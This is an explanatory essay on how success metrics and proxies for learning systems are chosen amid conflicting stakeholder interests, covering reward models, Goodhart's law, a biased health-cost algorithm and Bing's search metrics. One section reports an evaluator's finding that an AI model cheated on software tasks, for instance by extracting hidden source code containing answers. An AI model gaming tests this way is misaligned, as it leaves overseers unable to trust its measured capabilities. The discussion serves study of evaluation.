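# Choosing a success metric for a learning system when stakeholders disagree

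## What a success metric is and who has a stake in it

A success metric is a number people use to train or judge a learning system. A learning system is software that develops its behaviour from data and feedback, rather than from rules a programmer wrote out. Social media feeds, chatbots and many route planners are examples. Each has at least one metric, such as clicks, approval ratings or minutes saved on a journey. Engineers choose the metric, and training changes the system's behaviour to raise it, which affects many people who had no part in the choice. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they have a say in how it runs. Stakeholders often want different metrics, even when they all fully understand the system.

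### How a system comes to raise a number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat registers the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 otherwise. The rule that links the temperature to the switch is its policy. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training makes the choices that brought reward more likely, and the thermostat settles into heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. Nobody writes this final rule by hand. Because the reward leaves out the heating bill, the policy isn't trained to reduce it.

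Training usually raises a running total of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is above 0 and no higher than 1. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes γ as the trade-off between immediate and future reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Somebody has to choose γ, and in a system that serves people, that means deciding how much weight to give next month's outcomes compared with today's.

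*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises (economists would call this a utility function), and that a bad measure makes a self-driving car's behaviour diverge from what stakeholders consider good driving. Changing the measure can change a system's behaviour even when its knowledge of the world stays the same. Gilbert and colleagues point out that two route planners with identical models of the traffic will send drivers down different roads if one minimises travel time and the other minimises fuel.

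Many learning systems don't learn by trial and error. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) says that most commercial recommenders are "myopic", meaning that they predict a user's immediate response to each item (watching, liking or buying it), combine the predictions into a score and show the items that score highest. The company then retrains the model on what users did next. The code may contain no explicit reward, but the choice of which responses to predict, and how much each counts, serves the same purpose.

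For a thermostat, the reward takes one line to write. Nobody can write the line for "a helpful answer". Developers of chatbots therefore show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which output people will prefer. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

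P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula gives A about an 88% chance whether the scores are 5 and 3 or 105 and 103. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares Lambert's title, concludes that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. The scores have no natural zero, which makes it hard to compare one person's scores with another's.

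Fitting a reward model also requires an assumption about how people choose. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) criticise the common assumption that people tend to prefer whichever of two clips of behaviour contains more reward. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the crash, while the other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward in the second clip, but the coming crash has not yet lowered it in the first, so people should favour the first clip under the common assumption. Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers favour the second. They also collected real judgements in a simple simulated world, and a model based on how far each clip departs from the best available decisions predicted those judgements better than the common model did.

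Training on human preferences combines these pieces in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early case from 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third. Leading developers now run many more rounds. For mathematics and code, they often reward the language model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, without using a reward model. When they do use a reward model, its score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly.

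### Reward, evaluation measure, business measure

Suppose a company runs a tutoring app that decides which lesson each learner takes next and which teacher gives it. During training, the system might receive a reward for every minute a learner practises. The engineers might instead judge the trained system by the learner's score on exercises the app has not shown before. The owners might look only at how many subscribers renewed this month.

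All three are success metrics, so people arguing about "the metric" may not notice for some time that one of them means the reward, another the test score and a third the renewals.

Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep a document, updated for as long as the system runs, that lists three kinds of measures separately: those in the reward, those that designers use to tune the system but leave out of the reward, and what they call oversight metrics, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. They also want developers to explain why they left the oversight metrics out of the reward. This explanation is useful because developers may leave a measure out for a sensible reason, such as its being slow or noisy, or as a way of not acting on it.

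A metric can shape a system even if it isn't part of the system's reward. Suppose engineers train twenty versions of an app, all rewarded for mastery of the material, and the company releases the version with the most renewals. Renewals then determine which version learners get. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, describe two general ways to use an overall measure. Developers can build several candidate systems and keep the one that scores best, as in this example, or they can build the measure into the algorithm itself.

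In practice the selection is less mechanical than that. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at large platforms, report that a company will usually try a change to its recommender on past data and then run an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else. Suppose the change makes a news feed more varied but reduces engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, comments and time spent. Staff have no formula for deciding whether the gain is worth the loss, so they negotiate. They work for the company, and most of them will be thinking about the measure by which its owners judge the business.

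### Who has a stake

Researchers have mostly measured how well recommender systems serve the people who receive the recommendations. Burke and colleagues consider more parties. One of their worked examples, a system that suggests course material to secondary school students, is close to the tutoring app. Students receive the recommendations. Teachers supply the content, both by making it and by choosing it from outside authors. The platform hopes to make money. Parents and school management don't receive recommendations, but they care about what the students study.

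Users are the most obvious stakeholders, but their short-term and long-term interests can differ. A learner may want tonight's session to be pleasant and not too long, but also want to pass an exam in June. Stray and colleagues note that entertaining material may satisfy a short-term need where more informative material would bring a longer-term benefit. Long-term interests are easy to neglect because the evidence about them arrives late. Burke and colleagues suggest testing, at the end of each semester, whether students who accepted more recommendations earned better grades, but by then the app has made thousands of decisions. A correlation also would not prove that the recommendations helped, since diligent students may both accept more recommendations and earn better grades. Still, a recommender can improve longer-term outcomes. Stray and colleagues cite an educational one that used reinforcement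 learning to plan each learner's sequence of material, which led to faster learning and more completed courses than a fixed order did.

Suppliers of content or labour also have a stake. For the app, these are the teachers and the people who make the videos and exercises that teachers assign. A music service also has two layers of suppliers, the performers whose recordings it recommends and the songwriters who collect royalties when those recordings play. Suppliers care about how the system distributes attention or work, which a measure of user satisfaction can miss entirely.

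The operator is the organisation that builds and runs the system. Some of its goals are close to those of users, since satisfied customers tend to stay, but others are not. Burke and colleagues give the example of an online shop that wants a larger average basket, a goal that neither the shoppers nor the sellers necessarily share.

Third parties are affected by the system but neither use it nor supply it. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a town in California where routing apps predicted a short cut through suburban roads that could not carry the extra cars. Residents had to put up with the congestion whether or not they used the apps. Parents, future employers and the school down the road are in a similar position with the tutoring app. Some third parties have power over the operator. In job recommendation, for example, an agency that enforces anti-discrimination law can impose binding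 requirements.

None of these groups is uniform. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) notes that researchers typically average a measure over all users, although subgroups may fare quite differently. Average mastery on the app could rise while the learners who started lowest fall further behind.

The groups also overlap, because one person can hold several roles. For example, a chemistry teacher might give lessons on the app while his daughter uses it to learn mathematics. As a supplier, he wants the app to spread lessons widely among teachers. As a parent, he wants it to send his daughter to the best mathematics teacher available, even if that teacher already gives half the lessons. If the company pays him partly in shares, he also has an interest in renewals. His daughter may well teach on the app herself in four years. When asked what they want from the metric, such people will give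 answers that depend on which role the question brings to mind, and adding up the members of each group will count some people twice.

### The tutoring app in numbers

To keep the disagreement easy to follow, this example includes only learners, teachers and the company. The company sells monthly subscriptions and pays teachers by the lesson. It is considering three policies to replace the present system, S. As in the thermostat example, a policy is a rule for what to do next, but here the rule picks lessons and teachers. Policy P results from training with minutes of use as the success metric. Policy Q results from maximising mastery of the material, which it does by relying on a few popular teachers. Policy R is also aimed at mastery but spreads the work among the teachers.

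Each party scores each outcome from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best for that party. The numbers are invented.

| Option | What it does | Learners | Teachers | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Maximises minutes | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | Maximises mastery, using a few popular teachers | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| R | Pursues mastery, with work spread among teachers | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| S | Present system | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| No agreement | Cooperation breaks down | 2 | 2 | 2 |

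From best to worst, learners rank the three new policies Q, R, P; teachers rank them R, P, Q; and the company ranks them P, Q, R. Each party has a different first choice and a different last choice.

Under P, the app fills the evening with material that keeps people on the screen, much of it too easy to teach them anything. Heavy users renew their subscriptions, so the company does very well. Teachers get somewhat more paid work than they do now, but a lot of it is dull. A learner may enjoy P's quizzes at the time and regret them during the exam, and the single score of 3 represents both reactions.

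Under Q, learners make the fastest progress because the app sends nearly all of them to the few teachers who get the best results. Those teachers are fully booked and the rest have very little work, so teachers as a group give Q a 3. The popular few would score it much higher, so the average again hides differences within the group. The company gains a reputation for good results but loses some customers sooner, since learners who have mastered the course have less reason to keep paying.

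R gives most teachers a steady amount of work. Some learners wait longer for a suitable teacher or get a less suitable one, and their score falls from 9 to 6. The company has more teachers to support and weaker results to advertise, so it likes R least of the three, though still a little more than the present system.

The parties could agree on every forecast behind this table and still rank the policies differently. A better prediction of how P affects exam results would make the learners' score more accurate, but it would give the company no reason to rate P as the learners do. Each column records how one party rates its own outcomes, so comparing columns requires a further assumption about how much a point for learners is worth relative to a point for teachers or the company.

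The last row shows the disagreement point, the economists' term for what happens if the parties fail to agree on anything. Teachers leave, learners cancel, and the company keeps a bare version of the app running. This is worse for everyone than S, because the present system also depends on teachers turning up and learners paying.

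## Turning a goal into a measure: how the target is chosen

Policy Q in the tutoring example maximises mastery of the material, but no instrument records mastery. The company has to train the app on something it can record, such as a learner's score on new exercises, a teacher's grade or an exam result. Any of these would be a proxy, or stand-in, for mastery. Anyone who uses a proxy is claiming that a higher number means more of what people wanted. That claim may be true for some people but not others.

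The same number can be a proxy for one party and a goal for another. For owners who care about income, renewals are close to the goal. When the owners present renewals as evidence that learners are satisfied, they are using a proxy, and a weak one if many learners forget to cancel.

Manuals for data analysts treat the move from goal to measure as an early stage of a project. In CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted, analysts work out what the business wants and then convert it into a problem definition. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, object that such manuals give very little guidance on how to do this. They describe the result as a "negotiated translation". People with different jobs argue about what the goal means and adjust it to suit the data and methods they have. For example, an employer who wants "good" sales staff may have personable people in mind but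 settle for people with high predicted sales because sales figures are easier to get, even though no calculation shows that this is what "good" means.

### A car-finance firm looks for good leads

Passi and Barocas base their argument on fieldwork at a large American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector. One of them worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, carried out more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes. The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or a short credit history. Car dealers pay for these details, and the trade calls each person a lead. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

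Staff disagreed about whether lead quality depended on a person's salary or on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so they narrowed quality to "financeability", the chance that a dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Dealers approve loans by different rules, so one dealer may approve someone another turns away. The team therefore planned to learn from each dealer's past decisions and send each lead to the dealer most likely to finance it.

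To match leads to dealers, the data scientists needed to know whom the dealers had approved. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to report their decisions, and few did. The data scientists concluded that they could not do the matching. They told the business team to invest in collecting dealers' decisions, and both teams looked for something else to predict in the meantime.

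The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, CarCorp could not obtain a person's exact score from a credit bureau without consent, and borrowers had no reason to give consent to a company that makes no lending decisions. CarCorp did have approximate scores for about a tenth of its leads, and these improved its predictions of who could get a loan, so the team set out to predict the score range of everyone else. But the firms that supplied the scores had divided the scale at different points. One might use a range of 476–525 and another 451–500, so the ranges overlapped and the data scientists could not use them as categories. The business analysts then suggested a single cutoff of 500, because market research and some word of mouth indicated that approval was much more likely above that score. From then on, the team defined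 a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500.

This made the problem simpler but didn't solve it. The 476–525 range included people on both sides of the line, and they were the ones the firm most needed to tell apart. At best, the data scientist's models did slightly better than a coin flip. He tried free tax statistics for each postal area, which didn't help. Experian, a credit bureau, sold richer data, but he couldn't find out whether it would help without buying it, and Experian's description of it didn't persuade him. The company halted the project two months later.

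The project started with a worry that dealers would stop buying. One business analyst attributed the failure to the kind of people in the data. He said it is hard to sort people around a score of 500 because a person can have bad credit for many different reasons.

Changing the proxy would also have changed who had a chance of getting a loan. Under the earlier plan to match leads with dealers, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to accept them. With the 500 rule, CarCorp might never refer a person with a score of 480 to a dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer, because it would have reproduced the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas a score rule might have sent them customers they would otherwise have overlooked. Which is better depends on whether one cares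 more about widening access to credit or about correcting bias among dealers. The team did not explicitly debate such questions.

Managers, business analysts and data scientists set the definition, and borrowers seem to have had no say in it. The team thought a good deal about what dealers wanted, because dealers could take their business elsewhere. Borrowers' only leverage was their legal right to withhold their exact scores, which made the proxy cruder but gave them no influence over what it was supposed to represent.

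A single abandoned project cannot show how common this is. Passi and Barocas picked it because the work of defining the problem was especially visible, although they report similar dynamics in other projects at the company. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) adds a little evidence from a classroom exercise. Working in groups, 37 students who had each taken at least one machine learning course turned a social problem into a prediction task. In the group that chose organ transplants, some members wrote that the task was to decide who should receive an organ, and others that it was to predict who would receive one at a given hospital. A model can learn from records of past transplants who would receive an organ, but not who should. The students had no customers to keep, so commercial pressure is not the only reason a goal changes when people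 turn it into a measure.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a proxy that was used nationally, unlike CarCorp's, which never went into service. American health systems were using a commercial program to choose patients for schemes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score by using insurance claims to predict how much their care would cost in the following year. Race was not among its inputs. Health systems automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the scheme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

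The researchers compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. The gap arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting treatment because of poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicts spending accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

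To estimate the effect on admissions to the scheme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

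| What the model predicts | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, a smaller rise than in the simulation. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the scheme partly to save money.

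The researchers took their results to the program's maker, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the maker replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

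Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* noted that the published study did not name the program, but regulators soon did. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that two New York state departments were investigating Impact Pro, made by UnitedHealth Group, and had called its results unlawful "whether intentional or not". The departments told UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum to stop using the program or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reported that UnitedHealth defended the product.

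### Worse search results, better numbers

A company can also pick a poor measure of its own interests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. The two main long-term goals of Bing's executives were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. In the group with the bug, searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Users searched again when they could not find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful.

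Nobody at Bing thought that worse results were good for the business, since users would eventually move to a competitor. To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of searches into three parts:

searches = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session starts with a search and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and search twice per session, for a total of 20,000 searches. If a bug raises searches per session to 2.2, the total becomes 22,000 even though nobody is coming back more often.

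The number of users can't be used to compare two versions, because the experiment's design determines how many people see each one. Searches per session are hard to interpret, because a fall may mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people return more often. Bing made it a key component of the measure it used to judge experiments. Kohavi and colleagues also advised against using revenue per user without other constraints.

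The new approach affected later decisions. Bing (2013) describes a test of extra site links that raised revenue but worsened the user measures, probably because the links took up too much of the page. Staff compensated by showing fewer advertisements per search. The feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, with no measurable harm to users.

Bing's staff could recognise the bad measure because they shared a long-term aim, keeping customers who would be valuable over many years. Users' interests counted because unhappy users could leave. Sessions per user would be a much worse measure of satisfaction for a tutoring app that a school requires its pupils to use. Even at Bing, staff assumed that a better experience would increase the number of users. Kohavi and colleagues say a controlled experiment cannot test this assumption.

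### What validation can settle

A critic could object that choosing a proxy is an empirical matter, because researchers can validate a proxy by checking it against other outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem with cost by comparing risk scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. Bing could follow its users for several years and see whether those with more sessions stayed. If checks like these can find the best proxy, the negotiation at CarCorp was needed only because the data were poor.

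Such checks should establish what researchers who design tests and questionnaires call construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept, or construct, it is supposed to represent. Evidence for it comes in several forms. If the tutoring company uses scores on new exercises to measure mastery of algebra, the exercises should cover the whole syllabus, including the word problems that are awkward to mark. The scores should agree with teachers' independent judgements and predict results in the June exam. They shouldn't rise merely because a learner has got used to the app's multiple-choice format.

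Evidence of this kind can rule out a proxy. If minutes of practice are unrelated to exam results, the company cannot defend minutes as a measure of learning. Validation can also show that a proxy works for one group but not another. It does not always require a huge amount of data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the least biased of three targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) from the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

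However, researchers have to decide what to validate against. When the health program was tested against costs, Black and White patients with similar risk scores had similar results. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that one could call the program unbiased on this evidence. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated it and nine other widely used programs, but judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, so its comparison could not have revealed that cost was a poor measure of illness.

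A randomised trial could inform the choice of target, as someone who holds that the choice is empirical could rightly point out. The scheme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and health systems had assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. A trial could test that assumption, but the people running it would have to choose an outcome too, perhaps fewer emergency admissions, better control of diabetes or lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues write that any of their three targets could be justified as a measure of likely benefit. More data would show how far the targets diverge, but not how much weight a health system should give its budget compared with its patients' diabetes.

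Validation can also fail in practice because, as Passi and Barocas point out, a test will not reveal an error that appears in both the training and the test records. For example, arrests are a common proxy for crime. A model that predicts arrests may do very well when analysts check it against further arrests, yet be badly wrong about crimes in places the police seldom visit. A good result on past data also does not guarantee that a proxy will remain valid once a system has been trained to raise it.

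The objection is therefore right about one part of the choice. Once people have agreed on a goal, evidence can show which proxies track it. Kohavi and colleagues similarly write that experiments can evaluate ideas objectively "provided there is agreement" on the criterion. The tutoring app's stakeholders have no such agreement, even if they accept the same forecasts.

### One set of tests, three results

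People who agree on the concept and have the same data may still have to decide what counts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to use software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

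Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

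| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first interval is wide, yet it excludes the estimates from both of the other methods. The choice of method also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

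METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a customer who wants working software, not a program that passes its tests by looking up the answers. But it may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Discarding attempts that involve cheating avoids this problem, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If cheating counts as success, the result partly measures skill at finding flaws in the tests, which might interest someone studying security.

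METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

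## Why pushing one measure damages what it leaves out

A proxy can stop tracking a goal once engineers train a system to raise the proxy, as policy P in the tutoring example shows. Learners who practise for longer under the present system may well learn more. But P maximises minutes of practice, much of the extra practice is too easy to help, and the learners' score falls from 4 to 3.

The general argument has three premises:

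1. The measure leaves out something that people value.
2. The omitted good competes with the measure for time, money or other resources, or it rises with the measure only within the usual range.
3. The optimiser, which may be a training process or a person working to a target, is strong enough to use up any spare resources or to leave the usual range.

If all three are true, raising the measure will eventually reduce the omitted good.

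The first premise is nearly always true. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a perfect reward is routinely impossible, just as contracts in practice cannot cover every eventuality. But an omission may be harmless, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A thermostat whose reward omits the heating bill may waste some fuel, but it can only switch a heater on and off. The tutoring app decides how learners spend their evenings, so it has many more ways to gain minutes while making something else worse.

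The second premise can be false while the present system is wasteful enough that one party can gain without another losing. If the company replaces that system with Q, which maximises mastery, the learners' score rises from 4 to 9 and the company's from 4 to 6, while the score for teachers as a group stays at 3. Once that waste is gone, one party's gain is more likely to be another's loss. For example, moving from Q to R gives teachers three more points and learners three fewer.

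The third premise is a matter of degree. Manheim and Garrabrant write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that the size of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy. A head teacher who glances at practice minutes once a term will hardly change how anyone teaches. Training that adjusts an app after every session can find many ways to add minutes, including some nobody at the company had thought of.

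### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when somebody tries to use it to control events. People now usually quote a later version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

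In **regressional Goodhart**, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the option with the highest proxy score partly means choosing noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

An **extremal** failure occurs when the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a reward model trained on answers of ordinary length, where the longer ones are better. The model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length stops improving them.

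In the causal case, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Learners who open the tutoring app every day may do better in exams because they are diligent. If the company sends reminders that get other learners to open it every day, those learners' exam results may not improve.

In the adversarial case, somebody games the proxy. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

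Regressional error alone usually leads to disappointment, not damage. Gao and colleagues show that if the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each extra point on the proxy adds this much to the goal on average:

variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores ten points above average on the proxy will be about five points above average on the goal. The gain on the goal is smaller, but a higher proxy score still means a better candidate. The goal falls only if something else happens, such as a change in the relationship between proxy and goal at extreme values, or competition for resources.

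### A teacher with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom studied competition for resources as it applies to pay, to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples is the American dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to teach the basic skills the tests covered.

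A simplified version of their model can represent a teacher on the tutoring app who spends t₁ hours drilling exam questions and t₂ hours explaining ideas. Exam scores give a noisy measure of the drilling, and nothing measures the explaining. The company pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured drilling. The company and the teacher together gain

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

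B is the benefit of the teaching and C is the teacher's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of making her income depend on luck, where r is her dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the noise in the scores. The fixed wage drops out because it only moves money from the company to the teacher.

The important assumption is that C depends only on total hours, so an hour of explaining takes the teacher as much effort as an hour of drilling. With even a small bonus, drilling also earns her money, so she stops explaining. With no bonus, she has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide her time as the company asks.

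Suppose she is happy to work 10 hours a week for a fixed wage, and the benefit is √(t₁ × t₂), so learners need both kinds of teaching. If she spends 5 hours on each, the benefit is 5. If a bonus persuades her to work 14 hours, all on drilling, the benefit is zero, even though the company pays her more.

Most teachers care about explaining, so they would not abandon it for a tiny bonus. Suppose a small bonus leads this teacher to spend 7 hours drilling and 4 explaining, while a large one leads to 12 and 1. The benefit rises from 5 to 5.3 with the small bonus but falls to 3.5 with the large one. A small bonus gets some extra work out of her, and the loss of explanation outweighs that gain only when the bonus is larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing for the same attention become harder to measure. So even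 a perfect measure of drilling would not justify a large bonus for it.

The company could also change the job. It could give one teacher a strong incentive to drill students and pay another a fixed wage to explain. Or it could restrict what teachers do, since limits on competing activities can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. Both options require the company to separate or at least identify the tasks, which may be difficult if good explanations come up in the middle of a drill.

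Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their analysis does not depend on risk aversion. Competition between tasks is enough, so the analysis can still apply to software, which doesn't get tired or worry about its income. A learning system has no real equivalent of a fixed wage, though, because without a reward it learns nothing from reinforcement. The closest equivalent is probably to train it only lightly on the reward, so that it keeps most of the behaviour it already learned by imitating good examples.

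### When any omission can be ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a system keeps optimising an incomplete measure indefinitely. In its example, the designer of a content recommender cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100. The designer rewards the system only for revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

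The table applies this rule to a feed with invented starting scores.

| State of the feed | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward (first two) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest total value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest reward | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward and the total value both rise, as the designer hoped. After the second row, the reward keeps rising while the total falls below where it started, so the designer can't tell from the reward alone when the total begins to fall.

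In this example the loss ends at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would not free any more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes worlds in which the loss can continue. It assumes that:

- people value every attribute, and more of any attribute uses more resources, so reducing one always frees some for another;
- the reward rises with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one;
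- the system eventually pushes the reward as high as it can go;
- moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded);
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these assumptions, optimisation will eventually push people's utility to or below any given level, however low. Even in the acceptable state with the highest reward, the system can still raise the reward by taking a little from an omitted attribute to increase an included one. The highest reward therefore lies outside the acceptable states, whatever minimum utility people set. The fourth assumption is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for it to hold, since each further gain in revenue is worth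 less compared with the diversity lost to achieve it.

The last assumption is the easiest to doubt in practice. Teachers on the tutoring app can quit. If P made their work bad enough, nobody would be left to give lessons and the minutes would fall too, so the reward gives the company some reason to keep teachers from leaving. It gives the company no such reason to protect people who cannot leave, or whose departure would not affect the measure.

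Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the system leave every attribute that the reward omits unchanged. Any increase in the reward is then a real gain, provided the included attributes are weighted correctly. But the system would have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things. The second is to keep updating the reward. At each step, people include the attributes whose improvement would currently benefit them most for the resources used, and they replace the reward before those priorities change. This guarantees an improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the system might waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the safest choice is to switch it off at once. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* mentions a similar practice in business, where the parties sign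 an incomplete contract and plan to renegotiate it when they know more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has only one human, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. With three parties, the instruction to include whatever matters most at present doesn't settle what to include, since teachers would include the spread of work and the company would include renewals.

### How far to push a reward model

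Over-optimisation means raising a proxy past the point where the goal behind it still improves. Gao and colleagues measured this in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

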